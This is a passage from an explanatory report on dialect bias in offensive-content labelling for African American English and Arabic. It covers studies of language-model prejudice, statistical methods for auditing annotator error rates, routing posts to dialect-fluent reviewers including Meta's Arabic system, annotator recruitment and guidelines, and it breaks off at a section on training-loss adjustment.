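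Researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English (AAE) or standard English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writers. No text mentioned race. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among Americans' top five stereotypes of African Americans in a 1933 survey. When the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly, the associations were much more positive.

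The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

GPT-2 and RoBERTa are the most important cases for working out where the prejudice came from. Their developers trained them without human feedback, so mislabelled tweets or biased preferences between answers can't easily explain the models' associations. Hofmann and colleagues point instead to stereotypes in web text, including parodies of AAE.

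They also compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, trained with it. When the researchers asked about race openly, GPT-3.5 showed weaker stereotypes about African Americans than GPT-3 did, but the stereotypes triggered by dialect did not differ significantly (their strength was 0.153 in GPT-3 and 0.187 in GPT-3.5). This suggests that feedback did little to remove the prejudice. The comparison used only nine prompts per model, so feedback could have made the prejudice moderately stronger.

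Unfamiliarity with AAE does not fully explain the models' stereotypes either. Larger models were better at predicting AAE text, yet their stereotypes were stronger. Hofmann and colleagues also tested text with random errors and other dialects, such as Appalachian English. They concluded that a general bias against nonstandard language could not explain the results.

So a dialect gap can arise without labels, as in GPT-2, and without pretraining, as in the word-counting classifiers of 2019. However, Hofmann and colleagues measured what models associate with a speaker, not whether they label a text offensive. A model could associate a writer with laziness and still correctly label their joke harmless.

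### How to separate the two sources

Human labels may mainly teach models to mistake profanity for abuse, while pretraining may teach them to associate AAE grammar with negative stereotypes. Harris and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human labels reacted much more to profanity than to grammar. By contrast, Hofmann and colleagues found that all eight features of AAE they examined, including habitual "be" and the spelling of "-ing" as "-in'", evoked stereotypes in language models. But the two studies measured different things, and the evidence about grammar is weak.

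A direct experiment would start with one pretrained model and a balanced set of AAE and standard English posts. Fluent AAE speakers and outsiders would each label every post. The researchers would train one copy of the model on each set of labels, then test both copies on new posts labelled by other fluent speakers. Because the copies share their pretraining, any consistent difference between their false positive rates on AAE would come from the labels.

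If the copy of the model trained on fluent speakers' labels still flagged harmless posts in African American English (AAE) more often than harmless posts in standard English, the labels would not be the main cause of the remaining gap. The researchers could then train a word-counting classifier, which has no pretraining, on the same labels. If the gap disappeared, pretraining would be the likely source. Otherwise, the AAE posts might be harder to classify from their words.

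Outsiders can't run the equivalent test on a chatbot without the developer's help. They would need the model from before and after preference training, and information about whether the people who chose between answers knew AAE.

Even a successful experiment would not completely separate the two sources, because each can contribute to the other. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the filters developers use to clean pretraining text disproportionately remove AAE. If developers trained such a filter on mislabelled posts, labelling errors would be one reason the next language model is trained on so little ordinary AAE. When a language model labels the training data for a new classifier, a prejudice it learned from unlabelled text produces errors in the labels.

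## Measuring the bias in a dataset

Whether people or a language model labelled a dataset, an auditor can measure the bias by checking a sample of the labels against more reliable ones. The audit has five steps:

1. Identify the dialect of each text.
2. Draw a sample with enough texts in each dialect and with each label.
3. Obtain reference labels for the sample.
4. Calculate the false positive rate a_g and the miss rate b_g for each dialect, with confidence intervals.
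5. Compare the dialects.

Correlating dialect with the existing labels, as Sap and colleagues did, takes much less work than collecting reference labels, but a keyword search can create a large correlation even if every label is correct. Suppose a dataset combines posts from a keyword search, 80% of which are truly offensive, with random posts, 10% of which are. If 80% of the AAE posts and 20% of the others came from the search, then 66% of the AAE posts and 24% of the others would be truly offensive.

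Comparing only posts from the same source, or on the same topic, would remove this gap. But controlling for individual words can also hide a real disparity in errors. If annotators wrongly flag harmless swearing in every dialect, and AAE speakers use it more often, their posts will receive more wrong labels. A comparison between equally profane posts would not show this disparity.

### Identifying the dialect

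Few datasets record which dialect a writer speaks, so auditors usually have to estimate it from the text. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the AAE detector that Sap and colleagues used. They started with 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent by 2.8 million people in the US in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the racial make-up of the census block group it was sent from, an area with about 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged these figures over each user's tweets to get the percentages of African American, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the areas where that user tweeted.

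The model has a list of word frequencies for each of these four groups and treats a tweet as a mixture of words from the lists. At first it knows neither the lists nor which list each word came from, so it assigns the words to groups over and over, updating the lists as it goes. Leaving out some small corrections, the probability that a word belongs to group *k* is proportional to

(frequency of the word in *k*'s list) × (n_k + 10π_k) / (n + 10)

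Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them are currently assigned to group *k*, and π_k is the user's census figure for that group. If three of a tweet's nine other words are assigned to the African American list and the user's figure is 60%, the second part is (3 + 6)/(9 + 10), or 47%. The neighbourhood therefore counts for as much as ten words, about the length of an average tweet in the data. A tweet's AAE probability is the share of its words that end up on the African American list. For new tweets, the model starts with equal weights for the four groups, so the probability depends only on the words.

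Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against features that linguists had already described. Users whose language the model strongly associated with African American neighbourhoods used habitual "be" before a verb 12 times as often in their tweets as white-aligned users did. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "talmbout" for "talking about", all but "brotha" were associated with the African American list.

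But the model processes words one at a time, so it can't distinguish the "be" in "he be working" from the one in "he'll be working". Its vocabulary also dates from 2013, and *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) points out that posts containing none of its known words get no usable score.

The detector can do much worse on other kinds of text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied it to C4, a large collection of web pages, and asked three native speakers of AAE to check some of the results. The speakers found features of AAE in 45% of the texts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those at 0.9 or above. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. An auditor who keeps only the highest-scoring texts may therefore get a smaller share of AAE.

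The alternative is a dialect density score. Dorn and colleagues calculated theirs by searching tweets for 15 dialect features, scaling each result from 0 to 1 and taking the average. They counted a tweet as dense in AAE if it scored at least 0.07, slightly more than the most a single feature can contribute (1/15, or 0.067). Across their Los Angeles tweets, the score correlated at 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the writer's neighbourhood.

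An auditor can see which features produced a density score and leave some out, such as the n-word. But software that detects grammatical features may be less accurate on AAE. Blodgett and colleagues found that a leading grammar parser of the time identified 80% of the relations they checked in white-aligned tweets and 64% in AAE tweets. For Arabic, the ALDi score that Keleg and colleagues used measures distance from the standard language but doesn't identify the dialect, so an auditor would need another way to tell Moroccan posts from Yemeni ones.

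### How the detector's mistakes distort the gap

If the dialect detector's mistakes are unrelated to the labels, they make the measured gap between the groups smaller than the real one. Suppose annotators wrongly flag 20% of harmless AAE posts and 5% of other harmless posts. If 70% of the harmless posts that the detector classifies as AAE really are AAE, the measured rate for that group is 15.5% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%). If 10% of the harmless posts in the other group are AAE posts that the detector missed, the measured rate for that group is 6.5% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5%). The measured gap is then 9 percentage points instead of 15.

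The detector's mistakes can also exaggerate the gap if it relies on the same words that mislead annotators. Suppose a quarter of harmless AAE posts contain swear words, and annotators wrongly flag 50% of those and 10% of the rest, or 20% overall. If the detector finds every AAE post with a swear word but only a third of the others, half the posts in its sample will contain swearing, and the measured rate will be 30%.

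Fluent speakers can correct the dialect assigned to each sampled post while they supply the reference labels. The auditor should also sample posts with low AAE scores, because some of these may be AAE posts that the speakers would otherwise never see.

### How many posts to check

The number of posts an audit needs depends mostly on the size of the gap it has to detect. A common standard is 80% power at 5% significance. This means that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. For false positive rates a₁ and a₂, the approximate number of truly harmless posts required from each group is

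n = 7.85 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is set by the chosen significance level and 0.84 by the chosen power. Detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 20% takes about 73 harmless posts per group, while detecting one between 5% and 10% takes about 430. The auditor won't know which posts are harmless until the reference labels arrive, so a random sample must be larger. If 90% of posts are harmless, it would need about 81 posts per group for the larger difference and 480 for the smaller one.

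A sample balanced by label can be much more efficient. Take the two groups from the earlier example, each with 1,000 posts, of which 100 are truly offensive. The auditor draws 100 posts labelled "offensive" and 100 labelled "inoffensive" from each group:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts among the 100 labelled "offensive" | 33 | 67 |
| Harmless posts among the 100 labelled "inoffensive" | 99 | 99 |
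| False positive rate if the auditor simply counts | 25% | 40% |
| False positive rate after weighting | 5% | 20% |

Counting posts directly in the sample gives the wrong rates because it contains far too many posts labelled "offensive". To correct this, the auditor multiplies the share of harmless posts found under each label by the number of posts with that label in the whole dataset. In the second group, about 180 of the 270 posts labelled "offensive" (67%) are harmless, as are about 720 of the other 730 (99%). The false positive rate is therefore 180 out of 900, or 20%. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 for a random sample of 200 posts.

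The miss rate b_g is much harder to estimate, because only about one in 100 posts labelled "inoffensive" is truly offensive. If the auditor happened to find three such posts in the first group instead of one, that group's estimated miss rate would rise from 9% to 22%.

### Who should supply the reference labels

Authors know best what they meant. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to submit a total of 729 of their own social media posts and label the emotions expressed in each, choosing from a list of 27 or "neutral". Three annotators who matched the author's age group, gender and race then labelled each post, as did three who differed in at least two of these. Measured against the authors' own labels, the average F-score was 0.32 for the matching annotators, 0.28 for the others and 0.40 for language models. The long list of similar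 emotions must have lowered all three scores, but even people of the same background clearly miss much of what authors say they expressed.

Most authors are impossible to reach, however, and volunteers choose which posts to share. Authors are also poor judges of offensiveness, because they may insult someone without meaning to, or deny an insult they intended. An auditor should check that "author" labels really came from authors, since most of those in Abu Farha and Magdy's study may not have.

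**A panel of fluent speakers** can label posts by people they don't know. In a study by Deas and colleagues, three AAE speakers agreed well on whether a text had features of the dialect (a kappa of 0.75) and whether a native speaker had written it (0.62). They agreed little on whether the text was appropriate for a language model to generate (0.19), and no more than chance would predict on whether it stereotyped AAE speakers (−0.02). A small panel may therefore be reliable for judging dialect but not harm. An auditor can allow for this by keeping each panelist's labels and recalculating the gap using only posts on which the panel agreed.

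Expert reviewers are the natural choice when the standard is a written policy, since they can learn its details and explain their decisions. But they are expensive and may not know the latest local slang. They can also disagree with each other, as Bergman and Diab's experts on Egypt often did.

The same people should supply the reference labels for both dialects, without seeing the original labels. If different people label each dialect, as in the study by Dorn and colleagues, a difference in strictness between the two groups can look like a difference in error rates. People fluent in both dialects could label all the posts.

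### Comparing the error rates

Suppose a random sample contains 73 harmless posts from each group, and annotators wrongly flagged 4 from the first group and 15 from the second. The false positive rates are 5.5% and 20.5%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 13% and 13% to 31%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 26 percentage points, so a gap of zero is unlikely even though the two groups' intervals overlap very slightly. The auditor should report this interval along with the difference in miss rates, because signal detection theory uses both rates to separate annotators' strictness from their ability to tell harmful posts from harmless ones.

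These calculations treat each label as independent. If one harsh annotator made 10 of the 15 errors, the audit has mostly measured that person's labelling. An auditor who knows which annotator assigned each label can check for this by repeating the calculation many times with randomly chosen sets of annotators and seeing how much the gap varies.

### Agreement within and between groups

Some methods can reveal bias without a full set of reference labels. The simplest is to check whether fluent speakers agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators:

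κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose a fluent speaker labels 10 of 100 posts offensive, and an outsider labels 30 offensive, including 8 of the fluent speaker's 10. They agree on those 8 and on the 68 that neither labels offensive, so p_o is 0.76. The value of p_e is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66, so kappa is 0.29. If a second fluent speaker also labelled 10 posts offensive, including 8 of the first speaker's, the two fluent speakers would have a kappa of 0.78.

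In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) express this comparison as a single number by dividing agreement within a group by agreement between that group and everyone else. A result above 1 means that members of the group agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test whether the result could be due to chance, they shuffle the annotators' group memberships many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce a result at least as extreme. This test doesn't require the labels to be independent, but it needs enough annotators. With two fluent speakers and two outsiders, there are only six ways to assign the memberships, so the p-value can't be lower than about 17%.

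A dialect audit needs a separate ratio for each dialect. If the ratio is well above 1 for AAE posts and close to 1 for standard English, fluent speakers probably share an understanding of AAE that outsiders lack. They might also share a different standard for what counts as offensive, and the ratio can't distinguish these explanations or show which group is right.

Agreement among the outsiders can also help show whether they share a misreading. If they do, they should agree with each other more than with fluent speakers. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, outsiders often agreed with fluent speakers more than with each other. This suggests that the outsiders were inconsistent rather than that they shared a misreading, though the comparison included tweets with little or no AAE.

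### Pairs of texts with the same meaning

An auditor can test annotators for bias with matched pairs like those Törnberg used on language models, giving the two versions of each text to different annotators at random. Suppose that annotators flag only the AAE version in 22 of 200 pairs and only the standard version in 8, and treat the two alike in the other 170. Without bias, the 30 mismatches should divide about evenly, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time. The keyword searches and topics that distort simple correlations can't explain the difference, because both versions have the same content.

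Comparing the labels annotators give to African-American English (AAE) and standard English versions of the same text is a reliable test of bias only if the versions match well. For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to translate 2,019 AAE tweets into standard English. Native speakers checked 156 of the pairs and judged that 90% had the same intent. The workers had instructions to translate the n-word but keep other swear words, so an annotator who flags only the AAE version may be reacting to the n-word rather than to the rest of the dialect.

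For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), four AAE speakers wrote the standard English versions, which should reduce misunderstandings but limits the number of text pairs. Software is faster, and *VALUE* (2022) describes a program that converts standard English into AAE, partly by replacing words from a list of 1,988 word pairs, such as "press" and "mash". The program chooses at random when a word has several replacements, and a program that ignores context could turn a "press conference" into a "mash conference". Annotators who react badly to such a text may be reacting to the nonsense rather than the dialect.

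*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) uses both matched pairs and unrelated tweets in the two dialects. The pairs control for meaning, and the unrelated tweets show whether a result also appears in untranslated text.

Matched pairs are best for testing annotators or models before they label a dataset. The pairs can't show how many labels in an existing dataset are wrong, because the dataset contains only one version of each text.

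### Item response models

An item response model estimates how hateful each text is and how strict each annotator is at the same time. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied one to 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. About 10,000 annotators had rated the comments on ten questions, for instance about insults, disrespect and violence. The model predicts the choice between neighbouring points on a rating scale:

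log[P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

- θ is the comment's hatefulness.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. A comment has to be more hateful to score highly for genocide than for disrespect.
- α is the annotator's reluctance to give high ratings. The paper calls this "severity", although annotators with a high α find *less* hate.
- τ_k allows for some ratings being rarer than others.

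In this basic form, an annotator's reluctance is the same for every comment. Sachdeva and colleagues tested in three ways whether it depended on whom a comment targeted.

They first fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, then compared the values of α for 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds. For equally hateful comments, the median Black annotator's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white, which would raise a 30% chance to 38%. For the median white annotator, the odds were 0.97 times as high. Annotators in both groups varied widely.

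Next, they added an adjustment for each annotator and target group. Most were not significantly different from zero, which is unsurprising because each annotator had rated, on average, no more than about six of these comments.

Finally, they estimated an adjustment for each of the 64 pairings of eight annotator groups with eight target groups. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators gave significantly higher ratings to comments targeting their own group. Latinx annotators did not, even though they supplied plenty of ratings.

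An auditor could use the same method for dialect by replacing the target group with the text's dialect and the annotator's race with their fluency in AAE. The adjustment would show whether annotators who aren't fluent rate AAE posts more harshly than fluent annotators do when the posts' estimated offensiveness is the same. This works only if both groups label posts in both dialects.

The model can't show which group is right, because it estimates a post's offensiveness from the same annotators' ratings. Suppose outsiders add one point on the model's scale to every AAE post, fluent speakers add nothing, and 90% of the annotators are outsiders. The model's estimates for AAE posts will rise by about 0.9, so outsiders will seem only 0.1 too harsh and fluent speakers 0.9 too lenient. If all the annotators are outsiders, the estimates will be a full point too high and the model will detect no bias.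 Reference labels for even some of the posts would help reveal the error.

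## Choosing, routing and instructing annotators

An audit finds errors only after someone has paid for the labels. A dataset's creators can also try to prevent errors by choosing who labels each text and what instructions they get. Researchers often recommend these measures but have rarely tested whether they lower error rates.

### Sending texts to people who know the dialect

Routing means sending each text to annotators who know its dialect. Bergman and Diab describe how to do this for Arabic:

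1. Test applicants on a particular variety and on the local culture and politics that its speakers refer to. Many ready-made Arabic tests cover only Modern Standard Arabic, so they can't replace this step.
2. Identify the variety of each text, by hand or with software, and put the text in a queue for annotators who know that variety.
3. Let annotators skip a text or send it to another queue, and record these cases so that developers can improve the sorting.

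The last step is necessary because sorting often fails. Bergman and Diab first sorted their Facebook posts mainly by IP address, which gives a user's approximate location. If they had assigned posts to annotators by location alone, about three quarters of the Arabic items in the Saudi sample would have gone to the wrong people.

Even imperfect routing could greatly reduce labelling errors. In the earlier voting example, fluent speakers mislabelled 10% of harmless dialect posts and outsiders 40%, and a majority of three randomly assigned annotators was wrong about 30% of the time. If software sends 80% of these posts to three fluent speakers and the rest to three outsiders, the majority is wrong 9% of the time. If the outsiders send back half of the misrouted posts for fluent speakers to label, the error rate falls to 6%.

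Those error rates are invented, and the studies of Moroccan annotators and of Arabic sarcasm provide only limited support for routing. Nobody seems to have published a trial that routes a random half of a dataset, assigns the other half in the usual way, and compares both sets of labels with those of a separate panel of fluent speakers.

### Routing only the strongly dialectal texts

Keleg and colleagues propose a cheaper rule, in which speakers of any dialect label texts close to Modern Standard Arabic and only texts with a high ALDi score go to native speakers of the dialect.

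The saving depends on the dataset. In a collection of deleted comments from Al Jazeera's website, 63% of the texts scored below 0.1, so native speakers of particular dialects would have to label at most 37%. In a set of YouTube comments only 10% scored that low, and in a collection chosen for its distinctive dialect words fewer than 1% did.

Strongly dialectal texts are also the easiest to sort. In the two datasets where annotators could label a text's dialect as Modern Standard Arabic, they agreed least about texts in the middle of the scale, probably because they could see that a text was dialectal but not tell which dialect it was in. Software may well have the same difficulty.

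Keleg and colleagues based the rule on agreement between annotators and did not measure whether outsiders label low-scoring texts correctly. A short post mostly in standard Arabic could still contain one local insult or refer to a local politician foreigners have never heard of. Before adopting a cut-off, a project could have native speakers relabel a sample of the texts below it.

### Meta's dialect routing

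The best-known use of routing is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, called for a review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, a business network and consultancy, to examine its moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021 (BSR, 2022).

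BSR found more over-enforcement (wrongly removed posts and wrongly penalised accounts) per user for Arabic content than for Hebrew content. It published no rates because the internal data did not meet its standard for disclosure. Errors per user also differ from a false positive rate, because a group that posts more during a crisis will have more errors per user even when moderators are equally accurate about everyone's posts.

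BSR suggested that Arabic posts might not have reached reviewers who understood their dialect, and asked Meta to investigate. Other causes were also plausible. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it detected more Arabic posts. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and there were too few reviewers. Some mistakes were unrelated to dialect, as when a contractor's employee copied terms from a US sanctions list and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques.

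BSR also warned that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because they had learned from decisions by reviewers who lacked the necessary linguistic and cultural knowledge. It made 21 recommendations, including that Meta continue developing ways to route Arabic posts by dialect or region. Meta at first agreed only to assess whether this was feasible.

*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) draws on interviews from the spring of 2024 with six current and former moderators employed by contractors in the Maghreb. The moderators had to pass a test on the various Arabic dialects to get the job, but then received posts from any Arab country. One said that most mistakes came from not understanding the language.

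In November 2024, Meta launched its routing system, which detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to the reviewers most likely to understand it. The old system had treated Arabic as one language and sent posts to whichever moderators had time. In its final update on the BSR review, Meta (2025) marked the recommendation as complete and said it *expected* more accurate enforcement and fewer errors.

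Meta (2025) made a stronger claim in its human rights report for 2024, published the same month. It stated that in Sudan the change had already led to more posts being reviewed, with higher precision and fewer errors. Neither document gives an error rate. Precision usually means the share of removed posts that broke the rules. A company can raise it just by removing fewer doubtful posts, which lets more abuse through. Because the report covers only 2024, the claim may rest on a few weeks of moderation after the November launch.

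Later figures would be hard to interpret anyway. Meta (2026) reports that it relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025 and began requiring much more confidence before removing most posts. Wrongful removals of Arabic posts could have fallen after that even if routing had no effect. A fair test would compare routed and unrouted posts from the same weeks. Meta may have some of the necessary data, since Paul (2024) reported in *Israel/OPT* that the company had an internal system for evaluating its moderation of Arabic.

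ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a joint letter from 12 civil society organisations, called Meta's dialect routing incomplete and asked for accuracy figures on all the changes the company had made in response to BSR. The organisations sent it on 30 October, just before the launch. After Meta published its report for 2024, SMEX, a digital rights organisation, welcomed the admission that Arabic is not one language but asked whether Meta would apply the system outside Sudan. Meta's descriptions imply that the system is not limited to Sudan, but the company reports a result only for that country. SMEX also says that Meta severely over-moderated Palestinian posts throughout 2024, but most of that year came before the launch, so the complaint is weak evidence about whether routing works.

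Fewer people may soon be doing this work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would rely more on AI and less on contractors. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the new models are trained on reviewers' past decisions. If those include decisions from before November 2024, the models are being trained partly on the work of moderators who didn't know the dialect. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before using it. For an Arabic post, that comparison is useful only if the reviewer understands the post.

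### Whom to recruit

Routing requires somebody to decide who knows a dialect. Race is a poor guide for AAE, so dataset creators usually ask applicants, test them, or go by nationality or residence. Each criterion admits some of the wrong people and excludes some of the right ones:

| Criterion | Who may get in by mistake | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported fluency | People who overrate what they know from television or music | Speakers who think of their dialect as "bad" English or Arabic |
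| A test | People who know the grammar but not the place | Fluent speakers, if the official answers are wrong |
| Nationality | People from another region of the country, or raised abroad | Speakers with a different passport |
| Residence | Recent immigrants | Emigrants and refugees |

Self-reports are easy to collect but unreliable. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, asked four annotators whether they were familiar with any dialects or styles of English more common in minority communities. All four said yes, but one also reported finding many AAE tweets hard to understand. The question was too vague to be much use, since an annotator who knew a different dialect but not AAE could honestly answer yes.

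A qualifying test works better when it covers the knowledge the labelling task requires. The annotators who marked features such as habitual "be" for *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (2025) had to qualify after training, which suits a project about grammar. For offensiveness or sarcasm, applicants should have to explain what a post means, because someone can spot a habitual "be" and still not realise that the post is a joke. Fluent speakers should write the test's answers. Texts whose authors have explained what they meant would be even better test material.

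People from the same country can speak English very differently. When Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) developed rules for converting American English into eight other varieties in *DialectLLM*, they defined dialects by country. Where they couldn't find an expert linguist for a dialect, they recruited three people from different backgrounds, such as Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa annotators for Nigerian English. This includes more kinds of speaker, but three people can't represent a country of Nigeria's size.

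Residence alone is probably the weakest criterion for choosing annotators. A pilot for the MuDAS project used only residence and admitted people whose labels diverged. War has also displaced many of the people who know Syrian or Sudanese Arabic best, so where they live no longer matches their dialect.

No study seems to have compared the error rates of annotators chosen in these four ways. Until one does, it makes sense to use nationality, residence or self-reports to find applicants and a test to choose among them.

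### What detailed criteria change

Clear instructions can make annotators far more consistent, as the randomised experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed for hate speech.

Hou tested criteria meant specifically to protect casual and nonstandard English. The annotators labelled 400 tweets from the 2017 Davidson dataset. Two of them simply answered whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. The other two followed a scoring guide that splits the decision into two parts:

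- **Aggression.** An insult, slur or swear word scores one point. Anything that intensifies it, such as a command or a rhetorical question, adds half a point.
- **Direction.** The annotator decides whether the tweet explicitly targets other people.

A tweet counts as toxic only if it is both aggressive and directed at someone. Hou gives the example of an AAE tweet about a woman who is obsessed with her boyfriend. The tweet counts as mildly aggressive because it contains "bitch" and the "-a" spelling of the n-word, but it is not toxic because it isn't directed at anyone.

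| | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Share of tweets each annotator labelled toxic | about 54% and 67% | about 81% and 82% |

Hou reports the first two rows. The last row follows from them and from the agreement figures for the other pairs of annotators, because agreement and kappa together reveal how often people used each label. (The same figures would also fit if "toxic" and "not toxic" were swapped throughout, but that is incompatible with how often the annotators found tweets aggressive and directed at someone.)

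The annotators who were given criteria agreed with each other more, but they also labelled more tweets toxic, even though the guide was designed to prevent false positives. Many of these tweets may be abusive, since the dataset came from a search for hateful words. Without labels from fluent AAE speakers, nobody can tell which pair made fewer errors.

The pairs also differed in background and training, not only in whether they used the criteria. Both annotators who used the criteria were linguistics students with five hours of training, and one had studied a collection of AAE texts. The other pair was a marketing student and a linguistics student, neither trained for the task. With only two people in each condition, the marketing student's difficulties alone could account for much of the gap.

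The marketing student rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, writing "many African American English I found hard to understand accurately", and was still confused about many tweets a month later. One annotator who had criteria thought AAE was "not really an issue" because the guide works at the level of words, so a phrase counts as aggressive if some people regard it as aggressive, however the writer used it.

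That makes labelling easier for someone who doesn't know the dialect, but the rule then reflects how an outsider reads the words. The requirement that a tweet target somebody protects writers who swear about their own bad day, but it does much less for friends who insult each other affectionately. Their posts contain listed words and address another person, so the label depends on whether the annotator recognises the insult as a joke.

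Guidelines can give annotators knowledge of dialects. Elswah's interviewees said that Meta keeps a separate list of slurs for each country. With such lists, a moderator who knew where a post came from could treat *zamel* as a slur in a Moroccan post and as a kind of song in a Yemeni one. The notices in the experiment by Sap and colleagues did something similar for AAE, although nobody checked whether they made the labels more accurate.

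Adding rules can also cause confusion. TikTok gives moderators different cultural rules for different parts of the Arab world, and some of Elswah's interviewees could not keep track of them. Experienced moderators had to write their own explanations for new colleagues.

### Letting annotators say that they don't understand

A simpler measure is to add "I don't understand this text" to the possible labels. Hou learned of the marketing student's confusion only from a survey at the end, when it was too late to tell the student's guesses from considered answers. With the extra option, the difficult tweets could have gone to someone else.

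The option to return a text works only if annotators are not penalized for using it. A TikTok moderator told Elswah that they reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute for each. Moderators' evaluations depended on speed, volume and accuracy, and mistakes could reduce their pay. Under those conditions, people will guess unless the employer counts a returned post as finished work. But if returned texts pay the same as labelled ones, a lazy annotator could return everything, so a project should look at anyone who returns far more texts than colleagues with the same background.

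Even honest annotators won't return a post if they don't notice that a familiar word means something different in the dialect. The option to return posts should therefore reduce random guesses more than confident misreadings, and it can't replace routing posts to annotators who know the dialect.

### When authors can label their own texts

Writers can label their own text when the question is what they meant or felt, as with sarcasm and emotion. They can also say which dialect they were writing in, and speakers can correct transcripts of their own words. This avoids errors caused by an annotator's unfamiliarity with the dialect.

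It doesn't work for offensiveness, which depends on how other people take a post, or for breaches of a content policy, which depend on a rule. A project also has to recruit writers of each dialect, so it faces the same shortage of speakers as a project that recruits annotators.

### The costs of relying on insiders

Few annotators are available for some dialects. Keleg and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing sites may have very uneven numbers of speakers of different Arabic dialects, and that conditions in some countries make recruitment difficult. Better instructions also take more time. Hou's annotators who were given criteria spent 12 and 13 hours on training and labelling, while those without criteria spent about four.

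Routing also concentrates the work on a few people. If one annotator in eight speaks a dialect, sending all of its texts to those speakers gives each of them eight times as many of those texts as random assignment would. When the task is labelling hate speech, they may spend their days reading abuse of their own community. Moderators told Elswah about anxiety, depression and insomnia that had continued after they resigned. Their jobs had paid the equivalent of 400 to 600 US dollars a month. Poor conditions eventually make the labels worse too, because experienced annotators leave.

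Bergman and Diab recommend rest periods and psychological support, which they consider especially important for Arabic annotators because post-traumatic stress is common in the Arab world. In 2025 Meta released software that blurs disturbing images and videos or removes their colour. Similar software can't help with text, because annotators have to read an insult to judge it.

How finely to divide a language depends partly on cost. Bergman and Diab regard six queues as the minimum for Arabic: Iraqi, Levantine, Maghrebi, Gulf, Yemeni and Egyptian. But these groups are diverse. Moroccans and Tunisians often can't understand Algerian Arabic, and Elswah notes that *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. People also disagree about where some countries belong. The standard linguistic grouping puts Sudan with Egypt, which Bergman and Diab call questionable, while TikTok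 put it with Yemen and the Gulf.

Dividing the work into smaller groups gives each group better-informed annotators, but fewer of them. A project with 20 annotators could have about three for each of the six groups, but fewer than one for each of the 22 countries where people speak Arabic. Bergman and Diab suggest country-level queues for political content, where local context matters most. If a project can't afford good annotation for every variety, they would prefer it to cover fewer varieties than to label all of them badly.

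### Recording who the annotators were

A data statement, published with a dataset, describes whose language the dataset contains and who labelled it. For dialect bias, the useful details are which varieties the annotators speak, how the project checked this, how it assigned texts to them, and what instructions it gave them. Describing annotators only as "native Arabic speakers" is not enough, since that could include a Moroccan who labelled Yemeni posts.

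Kunilovskaya and colleagues found information about annotators' language proficiency for only about a quarter of annotation tasks. Each annotator's individual labels can also be hard to get. Keleg and colleagues found 28 Arabic datasets that seemed suitable for their study and wrote to the creators of those that had not published individual labels, but ended up with only 15 they could use.

A data statement lets later users see, for example, that nobody who labelled the Sudanese posts was Sudanese, so they can have those posts checked first, though it doesn't correct any labels itself.

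## Correcting biased labels after they have been collected

Someone who wants to use an existing dataset can no longer choose its annotators. Fluent speakers of the dialect could relabel every text, but that would cost about as much as making a new dataset. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train fairer classifiers on the labels they already have.

### Adjusting the training loss

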